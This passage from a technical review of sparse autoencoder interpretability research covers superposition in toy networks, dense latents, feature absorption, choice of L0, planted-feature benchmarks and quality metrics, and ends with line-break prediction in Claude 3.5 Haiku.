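The matrix M comes from the overlaps and mixes the inputs together. The neurons can lower the loss by fitting Mx, without computing any additional ReLUs. Several experiments support this explanation:

- With M set to zero, the network did no better than the obvious solution on sparse inputs.
- When the researchers took a network trained with mixing and continued its training on clean labels, it immediately went back to the obvious solution's loss.
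- As they made the entries of a random M larger, the loss fell until their typical size reached about 0.03, and then rose again.
- The neurons read from and wrote to mostly the 50 strongest directions of M, one for each neuron available.

The second experiment matters most because if mixing had only helped training find a genuine way of computing 100 ReLUs, that solution should have survived on clean labels. The explanation is still incomplete. A solution built by hand from M beat the obvious one and showed the same pattern as M grew, but it did not match the trained network's loss. The curves also come from single training runs.

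### Computation in superposition with a different loss

These results left open whether squared error was the obstacle. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection, which also removed the mixing, and trained the network on the fourth power of the error.

A loss based on the fourth power of the error heavily penalizes a network for ignoring half its inputs. An error of 0.5 on half the outputs and none on the rest has a lower average square than an error of 0.36 on every output (0.125 against 0.130). But its average fourth power is higher (0.031 against 0.017), so training on the fourth power would favor spreading the error across all the outputs.

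The trained networks behaved as expected. The standard deviation of the error across the 100 features, divided by its mean, measures how unevenly the error was spread. With squared error as the loss, this ratio was 0.999, because the network computed half the features almost perfectly and ignored the others. With the error raised to a higher power, the ratio was between 0.028 and 0.046 for five exponents between 2.5 and 8. It differed by at most 0.003 across ten training runs with different random starts.

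Each feature in the network has a codeword, a set of five to seven neurons to which it has a large positive weight, averaging 0.34. Its weights to the other neurons average −0.02. When one feature is positive and the others are zero, only the neurons in its codeword are active. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. There are over two million ways to choose five neurons from 50, so 100 features can have codewords that overlap only a little. The readout weights are close to the matrix that best reverses the input weights.

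To test the codewords, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activations produced by one feature and moved them onto the neurons of another feature's codeword. The strongest output switched to the second feature for every pair of features with codewords of the same length. They also replaced the trained weights with simpler versions and compared the losses:

| Network | Fourth-power loss relative to the trained network |
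|---|---|
| Trained codewords, with all other detail reduced to three numbers | 1.13 |
| Best hand-designed codewords, with three numbers | 1.12 |
| Half the features computed, with a constant offset for the rest | 26 |
| Half the features computed, the rest ignored | 28 |
| Random network | 56 |

A list of codewords and three numbers therefore account for most of what the network does. This is good evidence that it computes approximations of 100 functions with 50 neurons. Its outputs are about 81 per cent of their correct size, because reducing every output also reduces the false signals that overlap between codewords causes in inactive features. A network ten times larger spread its error almost as evenly, but the researchers did not check it for codewords.

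Other small networks have shown parts of the same pattern. In *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, Gibson trained a network to report which few tokens from a large vocabulary were in its input, and this network also gave each token a random-looking set of neurons. In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) trained 400 small networks and found that the choice of loss again made a large difference. They calculated how many features can be active before even the best linear readout must fail on at least one feature in the worst case. The limit was 1 when the loss was squared error, but when the loss was the fourth power of the error, it rose from 4.5 in the narrowest networks to 10.5 in the widest.

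The two sides of the dispute are compatible, because the original network did not compute in superposition but a closely related one does. Nobody knows which of the two networks is more like a language model. A language model's loss is calculated from its predictions, not its internal features, so a missing feature may raise the loss a lot in one context and hardly at all in another.

### Dense weights, activity and features

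"Dense" can describe a network's weights, its neurons' activity or its features, and only dense features contradict the sparsity assumption. Newgas's network has dense weights and dense activity. With the typical weights and three inputs on, 42 per cent of neurons have positive weights for all three and are active. Another 42 per cent have two positive weights and one negative, which puts them almost exactly at the threshold. But the features are very sparse, because only three of the 100 inputs and three of the 4,950 ANDs are on.

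Each feature in the fourth-power network uses only about a tenth of the neurons, so computing in superposition doesn't require dense weights or activity. The networks that track several hidden processes have the opposite combination to Newgas's, because their probability estimates are almost never zero, regardless of their weights.

Newgas's network is therefore compatible with most of the assumptions behind SAEs. A dot product can read each input and each AND, and few are on at once. The activation is also approximately a sum of contributions from each feature, if we count the ANDs that the network was trained to compute as features. We have to count them because the effect of turning on input 1 on the activation depends on whether input 2 is on.

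The circuit mainly casts doubt on a different assumption, which researchers often make after training an SAE, that each computation uses a small subset of neurons and connections. No such subset computes the AND of inputs 1 and 2. The answer can be read only from the combined activity of many neurons, as in the networks that spread an integral over their neurons. The circuit also casts some doubt on the single-dictionary assumption, because both AND and XOR can be read from the same neurons, and which one the network uses depends only on the readout weights.

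An SAE could still learn one latent for each of the 100 inputs and none for the ANDs. It would then have found real features but lost everything the layer computed. When only inputs 1 and 2 are on, adding up their separate effects reconstructs 89 per cent of the squared size of the activations in the table, but the readout 4(A + C − B1 − B2) gives 0 on this reconstruction instead of 1. A dictionary with 5,050 latents, of which six are active when three inputs are on, could keep the ANDs. Newgas did not test whether training an SAE would find this dictionary.

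### Latents that fire on a large share of tokens

SAEs trained on language models also produce dense latents, which fire on 10 to 50 per cent of tokens. These raise the question of whether language models have dense features, which Newgas's network does not. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents that fire on more than 10 per cent of tokens, mostly in Google's Gemma 2 2B.

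They first asked whether frequent latents come from the model or from the way SAEs are trained. They trained an SAE on layer 25, found the subspace spanned by its frequent latents, and removed that subspace from the model's activations. A new SAE trained on what was left learned almost no frequent latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of less frequent latents, the new SAE learned frequent latents again. The result held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and longer training did not make frequent latents disappear.

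This rules out the idea that SAEs create frequent latents whatever the data, because the latents depend on something in a particular subspace of the activations. But the experiment can't show that the subspace contains dense features. Many sparse features with similar directions could also keep a latent active much of the time, and removing the subspace would remove them too. Sun and colleagues suspect that some frequent latents are noisy mixtures of such sparse features.

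Many frequent latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions. An SAE needs such a pair to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative, and the pair is better understood as one signed variable than as two concepts.

Sun and colleagues sorted the frequent latents into six classes:

| Class | What the latents track | Where they are most common |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or whole text | Sentences and paragraphs in early layers, whole texts throughout |
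| Context-binding | The current topic, which differs from text to text | Middle layers |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on which token comes next, some of which control the model's confidence | Last layers |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | Final layer |
| Meaningful-word | Whether a word is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Early layers |
| Principal-component | The direction in which activations vary most | Various layers |

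It makes sense for several of these to be dense. For example, a model always has to track roughly how far it is into a sentence to predict when the sentence will end.

The evidence is strongest for the latents that control confidence. The activity of one pair closely followed the entropy of the model's output, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. Removing the pair's direction lowered the entropy, but much less when the researchers held fixed the normalisation step that rescales the model's activation. The model therefore seems to use this direction to adjust its confidence through that step.

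The context-binding latents are harder to interpret. In one text, one latent in a pair seemed to track facts about a casino and its opposite a search for a buyer. In another text, the same two latents seemed to track healthcare and a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered the model along such directions and asked a second language model to judge which latent's examples the generated text resembled. For the pairs that worked best, the judge was unsure in 2 to 5 per cent of cases when the examples came from the same text, but in 53 to 80 per cent when they came from other texts. The direction may work like a variable whose meaning the model sets for each text, in which case a fixed label for the latent would be wrong almost everywhere. The latents may instead represent something abstract that nobody has identified.

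The six classes cover less than half of the frequent latents, and the thresholds that define them are somewhat arbitrary. The classes show that some frequent latents carry real information, but not that most do.

### Penalising or ignoring frequent latents

Researchers at Google DeepMind have seen frequent latents mainly as a defect. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that SAEs are usually scored by averaging the interpretability of randomly chosen latents, which hides the problem. In the layer 25 SAE that Sun and colleagues examined, about 105 of the 16,384 latents were frequent. A randomly chosen latent would be one of these less than 1 per cent of the time, but an average token activates at least ten of them, so anyone trying to explain what the model is doing on a particular token will encounter them constantly.

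One response is to train SAEs with an extra penalty on latents that activate frequently. A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, a post about this approach, objected that these latents might be directions within a dense subspace, which the penalty would split up. The penalty could do the same to the probability estimates in the hidden Markov networks. The retraining experiment makes this objection more plausible, because most of these latents come from something in the model's activations.

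Ignoring frequent latents carries a similar risk. An analyst who filtered them out of Gemma's SAE would discard the pair that controls confidence, along with much of the model's information about its position in the text. But even if the analyst keeps them, their individual labels may be unreliable. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier version of the study, found that SAEs trained from different random starts recovered the same frequent subspace but divided it into different latents. Frequent latents almost always fire together with others, so the sparsity penalty does little to determine which set of directions the SAE learns.

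It is therefore safer to analyse the subspace first, by joining each pair of opposite latents into one signed variable and testing what changes when we move the activation along it. We can't tell whether latents are noise from how often they fire, but if removing a direction barely affects the model's output, the latents along it may well be noise.

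## When the true features are sparse directions and the autoencoder still misses them

An SAE can miss the true features even when the activations fit its assumptions perfectly. Data with planted features can show this if each feature is a single direction rather than a curved shape, and the features are rarely active and add together.

### Early successes with planted features

The first tests of this kind were encouraging. In Conjecture's 2022 report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge needed only a single-layer autoencoder with a sparsity penalty to recover the features. Not all of them had expected such a simple method to work, but several other people reproduced the result.

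The same method struggled on activations from a real language model. One reader suggested that the artificial data was too easy because it had few features relative to its number of dimensions, so the features interfered only weakly with each other. The researchers agreed that this probably explained much of the gap. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection to toy tests in general. These tests typically use about twice as many features as dimensions, whereas SAEs for language models often have 32 to 256 times as many latents as dimensions. The early scores were also averages over all features, and an average can stay high even if an SAE mishandles a few strongly correlated features.

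### Learning "red circle" instead of "red" and "circle"

A much smaller experiment, on a toy network like the one in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave a less encouraging result. The network had four features and two dimensions. We can think of the features as two colours, red and green, and two shapes, circle and square. Every input had one colour and one shape. The network stored the colours as opposite directions on one axis and the shapes as opposite directions on a perpendicular axis. But the SAEs mostly learned the diagonals between the axes, which stand for combinations such as "red circle".

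The sparsity penalty explains this, because one latent for the pair needs less total strength than two separate ones, as in the triangle. The SAEs learned the diagonals when the colour and the shape always had equal strength, and did so even more consistently when the two strengths varied independently between 0 and 1. With independent strengths, too, the diagonals need slightly less total strength, averaging 0.94 compared with 1 for the true features.

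Commenters replied that this was not really a failure. A plane has infinitely many pairs of perpendicular axes, and the SAE is given only points in the plane, which don't determine the axes the researchers had in mind. This argument is convincing when the strengths are equal, because every point then lies on a diagonal. The lead researcher accepted that the diagonals were the real features of that dataset.

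The reply is weaker when the strengths vary independently. The points then fill a square, which doesn't look the same from every angle. A point's positions along the two sides are independent, but its positions along the diagonals are not, because a point near the end of one diagonal must be near the middle of the other. The data therefore contains evidence for the original features, but an SAE's loss rewards low total strength rather than independence.

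The researchers also tried giving 75 per cent of inputs only a colour or only a shape. With independent strengths, the true directions have an average total strength of about 0.63, compared with 0.77 for the diagonals. More SAEs found the true features, but many still did not. The sparsity penalty no longer favours the diagonals, so some of these SAEs probably got stuck in a poor solution during training.

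### Feature splitting and feature absorption

Colours and shapes can occur in any combination, but many concepts form hierarchies. Lions, for example, are one kind of animal. Larger dictionaries often split general concepts such as "animal" into more specific ones, as Bricken and colleagues first noticed.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE trained on Gemma-2-2B in which one latent responded to words starting with a lowercase "l" and another to words starting with a capital "L". This kind of splitting does little harm, because each latent matches its label and together they still detect the letter.

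Feature absorption is a more serious problem. Suppose "animal" and "lion" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and a lion activates both at strength 1. If an SAE has one latent for each feature, its latents have a total strength of 2 on this input. If the "lion" latent instead points halfway between the two directions, it can reconstruct the activation alone with a strength of 1.41, and the "animal" latent can stay off whenever a lion is present. With λ = 0.1, this reduces the loss on lions from 0.2 to 0.141.

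This code is no worse on other inputs. The "animal" latent still works for every other animal, and the SAE doesn't need a latent for the "lion" direction alone because "lion" never occurs without "animal". The encoder can produce the code by subtracting the "lion" direction from the weights of the "animal" latent.

The SAE can also move towards this solution in small steps. Let δ be the share of the "animal" direction that the "lion" latent has taken over. The total strength on a lion is then

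(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

The first term is the strength of the "animal" latent and the second is the strength of the "lion" latent. Their total keeps falling as δ increases, from 2 when δ is 0 to 1.62 when it is 0.5 and 1.41 when it is 1, so gradient descent has a smooth path from the correct dictionary to the wrong one. Chanin and colleagues prove a similar result for dictionaries whose directions can have any length, where the total falls from 2 to 1.

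Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four perpendicular features and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. They then made one feature occur only when another, more common feature was present. The SAE absorbed the common feature exactly as in the "lion" example, but still learned the other two correctly.

Absorption is less complete when the strength of the general feature varies, because one latent cannot adjust the strengths of two features separately. This table shows how the SAE's latents responded in that case:

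| Strength of general feature | Strength of specific feature | General latent | Specific latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The general latent now makes a small correction, and it switches off when the general feature is weak. An analyst might conclude from the second row that the general feature is barely present, although it is at full strength.

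Absorption doesn't require a strict hierarchy. When the specific feature occurred without the general one 5 per cent of the time, the general latent's activation still dropped from 1.00 to 0.67 when both features were present. Removing the sparsity penalty doesn't prevent absorption either. Chanin and colleagues found it in a BatchTopK SAE, which has no penalty but limits the average number of active latents across a batch of inputs. Under that limit, using one latent for a pair of features frees another to reduce the error elsewhere.

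### The first-letter test

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in language models using the first letters of words, because the correct answers are known. They prompted Gemma-2-2B to name these letters and trained linear probes to read them from its activations. They then compared the probes with latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind.

One latent looked like a good detector of words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not fire on the word "short". A latent that responds to variants of "short" fired instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe for S as the first latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the first latent would have.

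Removing the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for the answer S far more than removing any other latent did. Removing only the part of that latent outside the probe's direction had no significant effect. So the model was using first-letter information that the SAE had put in a latent for a particular word.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the main latents are completely off and one other latent has a dominant effect. The measure also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because the model has by then moved the information about the letter to another position in the text.

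This is weaker evidence than the toy experiment because nobody knows whether "starts with S" is a single feature in Gemma. Either way, someone who labels the main latent "starts with S" after looking at its strongest examples would not discover that it misses "short". A latent for deception could have similar gaps, and checking only the inputs on which it fires would not reveal them.

### Activating the wrong number of latents

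Weaker correlations can also corrupt a dictionary if the SAE activates the wrong number of latents. Researchers usually treat the average number of active latents, called L0, as a trade-off in which a lower value gives a simpler code and a higher value gives better reconstruction. *Sparse but Wrong* argues that L0 has a correct value, the number of features that are actually active.

The main test used 50 perpendicular features with random correlations, and an average of 11 features were active at once. With an L0 of 11, the SAE learned every feature exactly. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several features. With an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures but many were correct.

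Suppose two perpendicular features, A and B, both occur at strength 1, but the SAE may activate only one latent at a time. The correct dictionary can then reconstruct only one of them, leaving a squared error of 1. If we tilt the latent for B by 10 degrees towards A, the error on the pair falls to 0.66, while the error when B occurs alone rises only from 0 to 0.03. The tilted latent therefore gives a lower average error unless B occurs alone much more often than with A. For very small tilts, the error on the pair falls in proportion to the angle, while the error on B alone grows with the square of the angle, so some tilt always helps in this example.

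*Sparse but Wrong* proves more generally that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error. In a test with five features, an average of two of which were active at a time, an SAE that started at the correct solution moved away from it when L0 was lowered from 2 to 1.8. Each latent picked up a positive amount of the features correlated with its own and a negative amount of those anticorrelated with it.

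This makes reconstruction error a misleading way to compare SAEs. In the test with 50 features and an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had an error of 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of an SAE with the correct dictionary.

SAEs whose L0 rose gradually from 2 to 11 during training still had many wrong latents, whereas those whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 recovered the features. It therefore seems safer to start training with too many active latents than too few.

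Nobody knows the correct L0 for an SAE trained on a language model. The paper estimates it from how similar the latents' directions are to each other, because latents that mix the same features point in more similar directions. On the planted data, this similarity was lowest at the correct L0. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. The SAEs were also best at detecting labelled concepts when L0 was around 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so they may be too sparse.

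But 200 is only a rough estimate. In one Gemma layer, the similarity was almost flat over a wide range. A single L0 can also be too high for some latents and too low for others. In the first-letter test, the best latents came from SAEs with an L0 between about 25 and 100, and the best L0 varied by letter.

### Thousands of features in a small space

Korznikov and colleagues made the problem harder by planting 3,200 features in random directions in 100 dimensions. The features occurred independently, so there were no hierarchies or correlations to exploit. About 20 were active on each input. To match this, the researchers gave each SAE 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

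The four designs compared were TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. TopK allows the same number of active latents on every input, while BatchTopK and JumpReLU let the number vary. Matryoshka has to reconstruct the activation from the first part of its dictionary alone as well as from the whole, which encourages general concepts to appear in that part.

When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three designs recovered almost none (BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200), but they still explained about 67 per cent of the variance in the activations. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to find the directions, so the other designs failed because of how they work.

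The researchers then varied how often each feature appeared, from about one input in 16 to one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others only 7 to 9 per cent. The SAEs recovered mainly the most common features, because rare ones contribute little to the average error.

Recovering a direction is also easier than telling when its feature is active. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a dot product of about ±0.1. If 20 features are active at strength 1, their overlaps with any other feature's direction typically add up to about ±0.45. About 40 of the 3,180 inactive features would then have a dot product above 1 by chance. An SAE that used plain dot products with the true directions would therefore mistake many inactive features for active ones, even with a perfect dictionary.

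### A benchmark with hierarchies and correlations

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a benchmark with 16,384 planted features in 768 dimensions, about 34 of which are active at once. Two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, and some are also correlated. Linear probes trained on the correct labels for the 4,096 most common features reached an average F1 of 0.974, so these features can be read accurately with a single direction each.

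No SAE did as well. The latents of the best design, Matryoshka, reached an F1 of about 0.88 for the features they matched most closely. Raising L0 made latents miss their features less often but also fire more often when those features were absent.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is how SAEs are designed and trained, not the idea that features are directions. But their experiment does not fully separate the effects of SAE design from those of dictionary size. The SAEs had only 4,096 latents, so none could have found all 16,384 features, and too small a dictionary also encourages latents to mix features. The researchers chose this size deliberately because SAEs for language models probably have fewer latents than the models have features. The results suggest that existing designs do badly under these realistic conditions, but some of the errors might disappear with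 a larger dictionary.

They also tested Matching Pursuit, a design that selects one latent at a time and subtracts its contribution before selecting the next. It reconstructed the activations best but had poor latents. When the researchers reduced the number of dimensions so that the features overlapped more, its reconstruction improved but its recovery of the features got worse. It apparently used the accidental overlaps to lower its error. This is another reason to be cautious about replacing an ordinary SAE's weak encoder with a stronger one.

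### Near-perfect reconstruction from a dense code

Theory predicts that an ideal sparse code for two nested features, such as "animal" and "lion", will merge them. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, tested when SAEs recover planted features and when they merge them, and found that the SAEs did neither. The data had 256 features in 64 dimensions, some of them in nested pairs. An average input had between four and eight active features. Plascencia trained 200 ordinary ReLU SAEs under ten combinations of dictionary size, sparsity penalty and share of nested pairs.

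None of the SAEs recovered the full dictionary, and none had a latent that met the definition of a merger. The criterion for recovery was strict, requiring a separate latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 for each of the 256 features, but the SAEs did not come close to meeting it. Under the best combination, they matched 3.6 per cent of the features on average, and the typical similarity between a feature and its nearest latent was between 0.47 and 0.73. Their reconstructions were still almost perfect, with errors of at most about 0.1 per cent of the activations' squared size.

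The SAEs could reconstruct well and still miss the features largely because so many latents were active. An average of 75 to 123 latents were active, making the codes 10 to 28 times as dense as the true ones. The space has only 64 dimensions, and 64 independent directions are enough to reconstruct any point in it if their strengths can be positive or negative. With even more latents active, an SAE can reconstruct almost anything.

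These SAEs were therefore not sparse in any useful sense, and the result is little evidence about SAEs with an L0 near the correct value. The sparsity penalty was probably too weak to compete with the reconstruction error. Even at the highest setting, λ = 0.01, the true code for eight active features of average strength 1.5 has a penalty of only 0.12. An encoder that approximated this code would get many strengths wrong because of interference, and the resulting error would probably add more to the loss than the sparsity removed. Raising the penalty might not help, however. The latents matched the features best at λ = 0.003, and at 0.01 the match was worse and even more latents were active. The penalty applies to the latents' total strength, so an SAE can lower it by making many activations small instead of setting them to zero.

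Plascencia ruled out some simpler explanations. Doubling the training time raised the median similarity only from 0.727 to 0.729, and a more common training method gave nearly the same result. Plascencia used that method to train another 3,300 SAEs over a wider range of settings and again found no full recoveries or mergers. A third of these SAEs had only 128 latents, too few to recover 256 features, but the rest had at least 256. All the runs used the same planted directions and the same basic design, so TopK might still do better on this data.

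### How much depends on the design

The planted datasets differ in how much their features interfere. For random directions, the typical interference relative to a feature's strength is about √(k/n), where k is the number of active features and n the number of dimensions. This allows a rough comparison:

| Planted data | Features | Dimensions | Active at once | Interference | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
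| Perpendicular features with correlations | 50 | 100 | 11 | 0 | All recovered at the correct L0 |
| Hierarchies and correlations | 16,384 | 768 | 34 | 0.21 | Average F1 of 0.88 |
| Nested pairs | 256 | 64 | 4–8 | 0.25–0.35 | Under 5% recovered |
| Independent features, equal frequencies | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | 0.45 | 99.9% recovered |
| Independent features, varied frequencies | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | 0.45 | 43% recovered |

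The last column uses different standards, so its numbers are not directly comparable. But the amount of interference clearly does not determine the result, since the data with the most interference also gave one of the best results when the features were equally common and the SAE used TopK. Absorption appears even when the features are perpendicular and don't interfere.

The ranking of designs also changes with the data. Matryoshka recovered features best in the benchmark with hierarchies, but it was one of the three designs that recovered almost nothing from independent features. This makes sense because its nested dictionary helps only if there are general concepts for the first latents to learn. In a variant of the benchmark where features' strengths varied more, ordinary SAEs with a sparsity penalty matched the directions best. So neither 7 to 9 per cent nor 99.9 per cent is a general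 estimate of how much SAEs recover. To tell which is closer for a language model, we would need to know how its features co-occur, how common they are and how much they overlap, which is part of what researchers hope to learn from SAEs.

### When recovery is possible in theory

A method can recover the true code only if no other equally sparse code would explain the activation as well. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) shows that sparse coding can recover individual features, even from neurons that respond to several, if the layer has enough neurons, the features are sparse, and small sets of their directions are always linearly independent. If the layer has too few neurons, recovery generally fails. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that a good dictionary does not guarantee recovery. For some dictionaries, two encoders can fit the data well with equally few latents yet activate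 different ones on the same input.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified SAE with no biases or sparsity penalty. It assumes that the network stores overlapping features as opposite pairs or regular polygons, as in the toy models of superposition. Under this assumption, an SAE with exactly the true directions is optimal, but the feature activations it computes can still be wrong.

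In one example, three features have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The first has its own dimension, and the other two point in opposite directions along a second dimension, so the activation is (0.5, 0.2). The SAE's code is (0.5, 0.2, 0). This reconstructs the activation perfectly, but it gives the second feature, which is the strongest, a lower value than the first and misses the third.

The SAE is not the only cause of this result, because the network lost information when it stored the features. Strengths of 1.0 and 0.8 in opposite directions give exactly the same activation as strengths of 0.2 and 0, so no method could tell the two cases apart from the activation alone.

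Cui and colleagues prove that the SAE recovers the code fully in the limit of extreme sparsity, where almost every input has at most one active feature. If the SAE also has as many latents as there are features, the correct dictionary is the only optimal one, apart from the order of its entries. For less sparse features, they suggest giving less weight to reconstruction errors in dimensions that mix many features, which made latents easier to interpret in their experiments.

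The theory helps explain why SAEs work on very sparse data, but it doesn't cover every way they can fail. Its model leaves out the sparsity penalty that causes absorption in ordinary SAEs. It also describes the best possible solution, which training may not reach.

### Reconstruction and other quality scores

Poor reconstruction can show that an SAE has lost information, but an SAE can reconstruct its input well without finding the true features. Matching Pursuit and SAEs with too low an L0 even improve their reconstruction by learning the wrong latents.

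Researchers therefore use other scores as well. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked three scores from SAEBench, a standard set of tests, on 35 SAEs trained on the benchmark with 16,384 planted features. He also included a perfect SAE, which had the true directions of the 4,096 most common features and output their exact strengths.

Sparse probing, which measures how well a classifier can detect a feature from only a few latents, was the most reliable metric. Its scores rose with how closely the latents matched the true directions, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 across tasks. But it could not separate good SAEs from mediocre ones. When the classifier could use 16 latents per feature, nearly every SAE scored above 99 per cent, although their average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

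The other two scores depend on removing latents. Targeted Probe Perturbation removes the latents most relevant to one category and measures whether this harms detection of that category more than others. At its standard setting, the score barely correlated with how well the SAEs matched the true directions. Spurious Correlation Removal measures whether removing latents can stop a classifier from relying on a misleading cue. At its standard setting, the perfect SAE scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. When 500 latents were removed, better SAEs tended to score lower.

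Chanin recommends against using either removal score. Both also behaved strangely on Gemma-2-2B, where they fell during training when many latents were removed. He could not use planted data to check how well language models describe latents in words, because planted features have no meaning to describe. This leaves one of the most common arguments for SAEs, that their latents look interpretable, without a test against known features. Korznikov and colleagues found that even SAEs with partly random weights can score well on interpretability.

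## Whether the small-network evidence carries over to frontier models

Small networks and planted data show how an SAE can go wrong, but not how often it does in a frontier model. The frequency depends on whether large models represent features in similar ways and on how SAEs behave when trained on those models.

### Reasons to doubt the comparison

Most of the small networks do a single task, and the addition network has hundreds of neurons to represent a handful of circles. A language model probably has far more features than dimensions, and most of those features are irrelevant to any given text. Fitting many features into fewer dimensions could produce codes that are unnecessary in small networks, or rule out some that small networks tend to use.

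The code a small network learns also depends on details of the set-up. The GRUs' code changed with their width, the 50-neuron network's code changed with its loss, and the number of circles in the addition networks changed with their architecture. If such small changes matter this much, extrapolating to a model with billions of parameters is risky.

These objections mostly concern how common a structure is, and they have less force against failures that come from the SAE's own training. Absorption, for example, can lower the loss whenever one feature implies another, whatever the size of the network. An SAE will also tend to tile any curved feature, so whether this problem carries over to large models depends on whether they have curved features that they use.

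The weekday circles and number helices suggest that the small-network findings carry over to frontier models. The candidate belief clusters in Gemma are weaker evidence. The most detailed example is character counting in a model that was in commercial use.

### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Much of the text that language models learn from, including source code, old emails and court rulings, has lines of limited width. To continue such a text, a model has to predict where each line will end. This is hard because the model receives tokens with no indication of how many characters they contain.

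In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. They removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks correctly with high probability at every width.

In the paper's main example, lines have at most 50 characters. The current line has 42, which leaves room for eight more. The next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters with the space before it and the full stop after it, so the model should start a new line. To predict this correctly, it has to use the number of characters so far in the line, the line width and the length of the word it is about to write.

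Gurnee and colleagues averaged a model's activations for each number of characters so far, from 1 to 150. The averages formed a curve that twists through about six dimensions, so the model doesn't store the count along a single direction. Yet a linear probe can predict the count from an early activation with an R² of 0.985. A nearly perfect linear probe can therefore exist even when the one-direction assumption fails.

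Interventions show that the model uses the curve. Removing the curve's subspace had a large effect on predictions only where the next token was a line break. In the "aluminum" example, the researchers also replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for other character counts. This changed whether the model predicted a line break, even when they replaced only the six-dimensional part.

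Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons for the curve. One is that keeping 150 counts distinguishable along a single direction would require very long vectors for the highest counts, whereas points on a curve can be well separated and still have similar lengths.

The other reason is that the model has to compare the count with the line width. It does this with attention heads, which score pairs of tokens using a dot product. If each quantity had a single direction, the dot product would multiply them. A count of 35 in a 40-character line and a count of 20 in a 70-character line would both give 1,400, although the first line has 5 characters left and the second has 50.

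Placing the values on a circle avoids this problem. In a simplified version, the model places a count of i at an angle of 2i degrees and a width of k at 2k degrees. If an attention head rotates the count by 10 degrees, its dot product with the width is the cosine of 2(i + 5 − k) degrees, which is highest when five characters are left, whatever the width. The addition network scores its candidate answers in much the same way.

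Gurnee and colleagues found heads in Haiku that do this with the real curves. The model represents the line width at the previous line break, and these heads attend strongly to that break when the current line is nearly full. A single head is imprecise, giving similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters left, but several heads with different offsets together show clearly how many characters are left.

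In its late layers, the model represents the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. A boundary fitted to average activations predicted line breaks in real text with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Knowing the mechanism also helped the researchers find text that interferes with it. Some of the counting heads also attend to "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the example drew these heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect.

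### Ten latents for one curve

The researchers found the curve with the help of a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that works across several layers. Its sparse dictionary had 10 million latents, and the ten that responded to the character count tiled the curve, as in the experiments with artificial circles. One was active between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. For most counts, two were active. Together the ten reconstructed the whole curve closely, with slight kinks near each latent's direction.

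The same computation can be described in terms of latents or geometry. In terms of latents, an attention head links "the previous line had 40 to 60 characters" with "this line has 35 to 50 so far", and the combination activates latents for an approaching boundary. In terms of geometry, the head rotates one curve to line it up with another. If ten latents covered each curve, describing a single rotation would take up to 100 connections. The latent description may be true, but it is needlessly complicated, and Gurnee and colleagues call the excess a complexity tax.

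The researchers would probably not have found the geometry without the latents. They first tried probes and interventions alone and made little progress, because they didn't know that the model represented the line width separately from the character count, or that it did so only at line breaks. The latents revealed both facts. But dozens of latents seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and the researchers could tell them apart only after measuring each one's responses to synthetic text with known counts.

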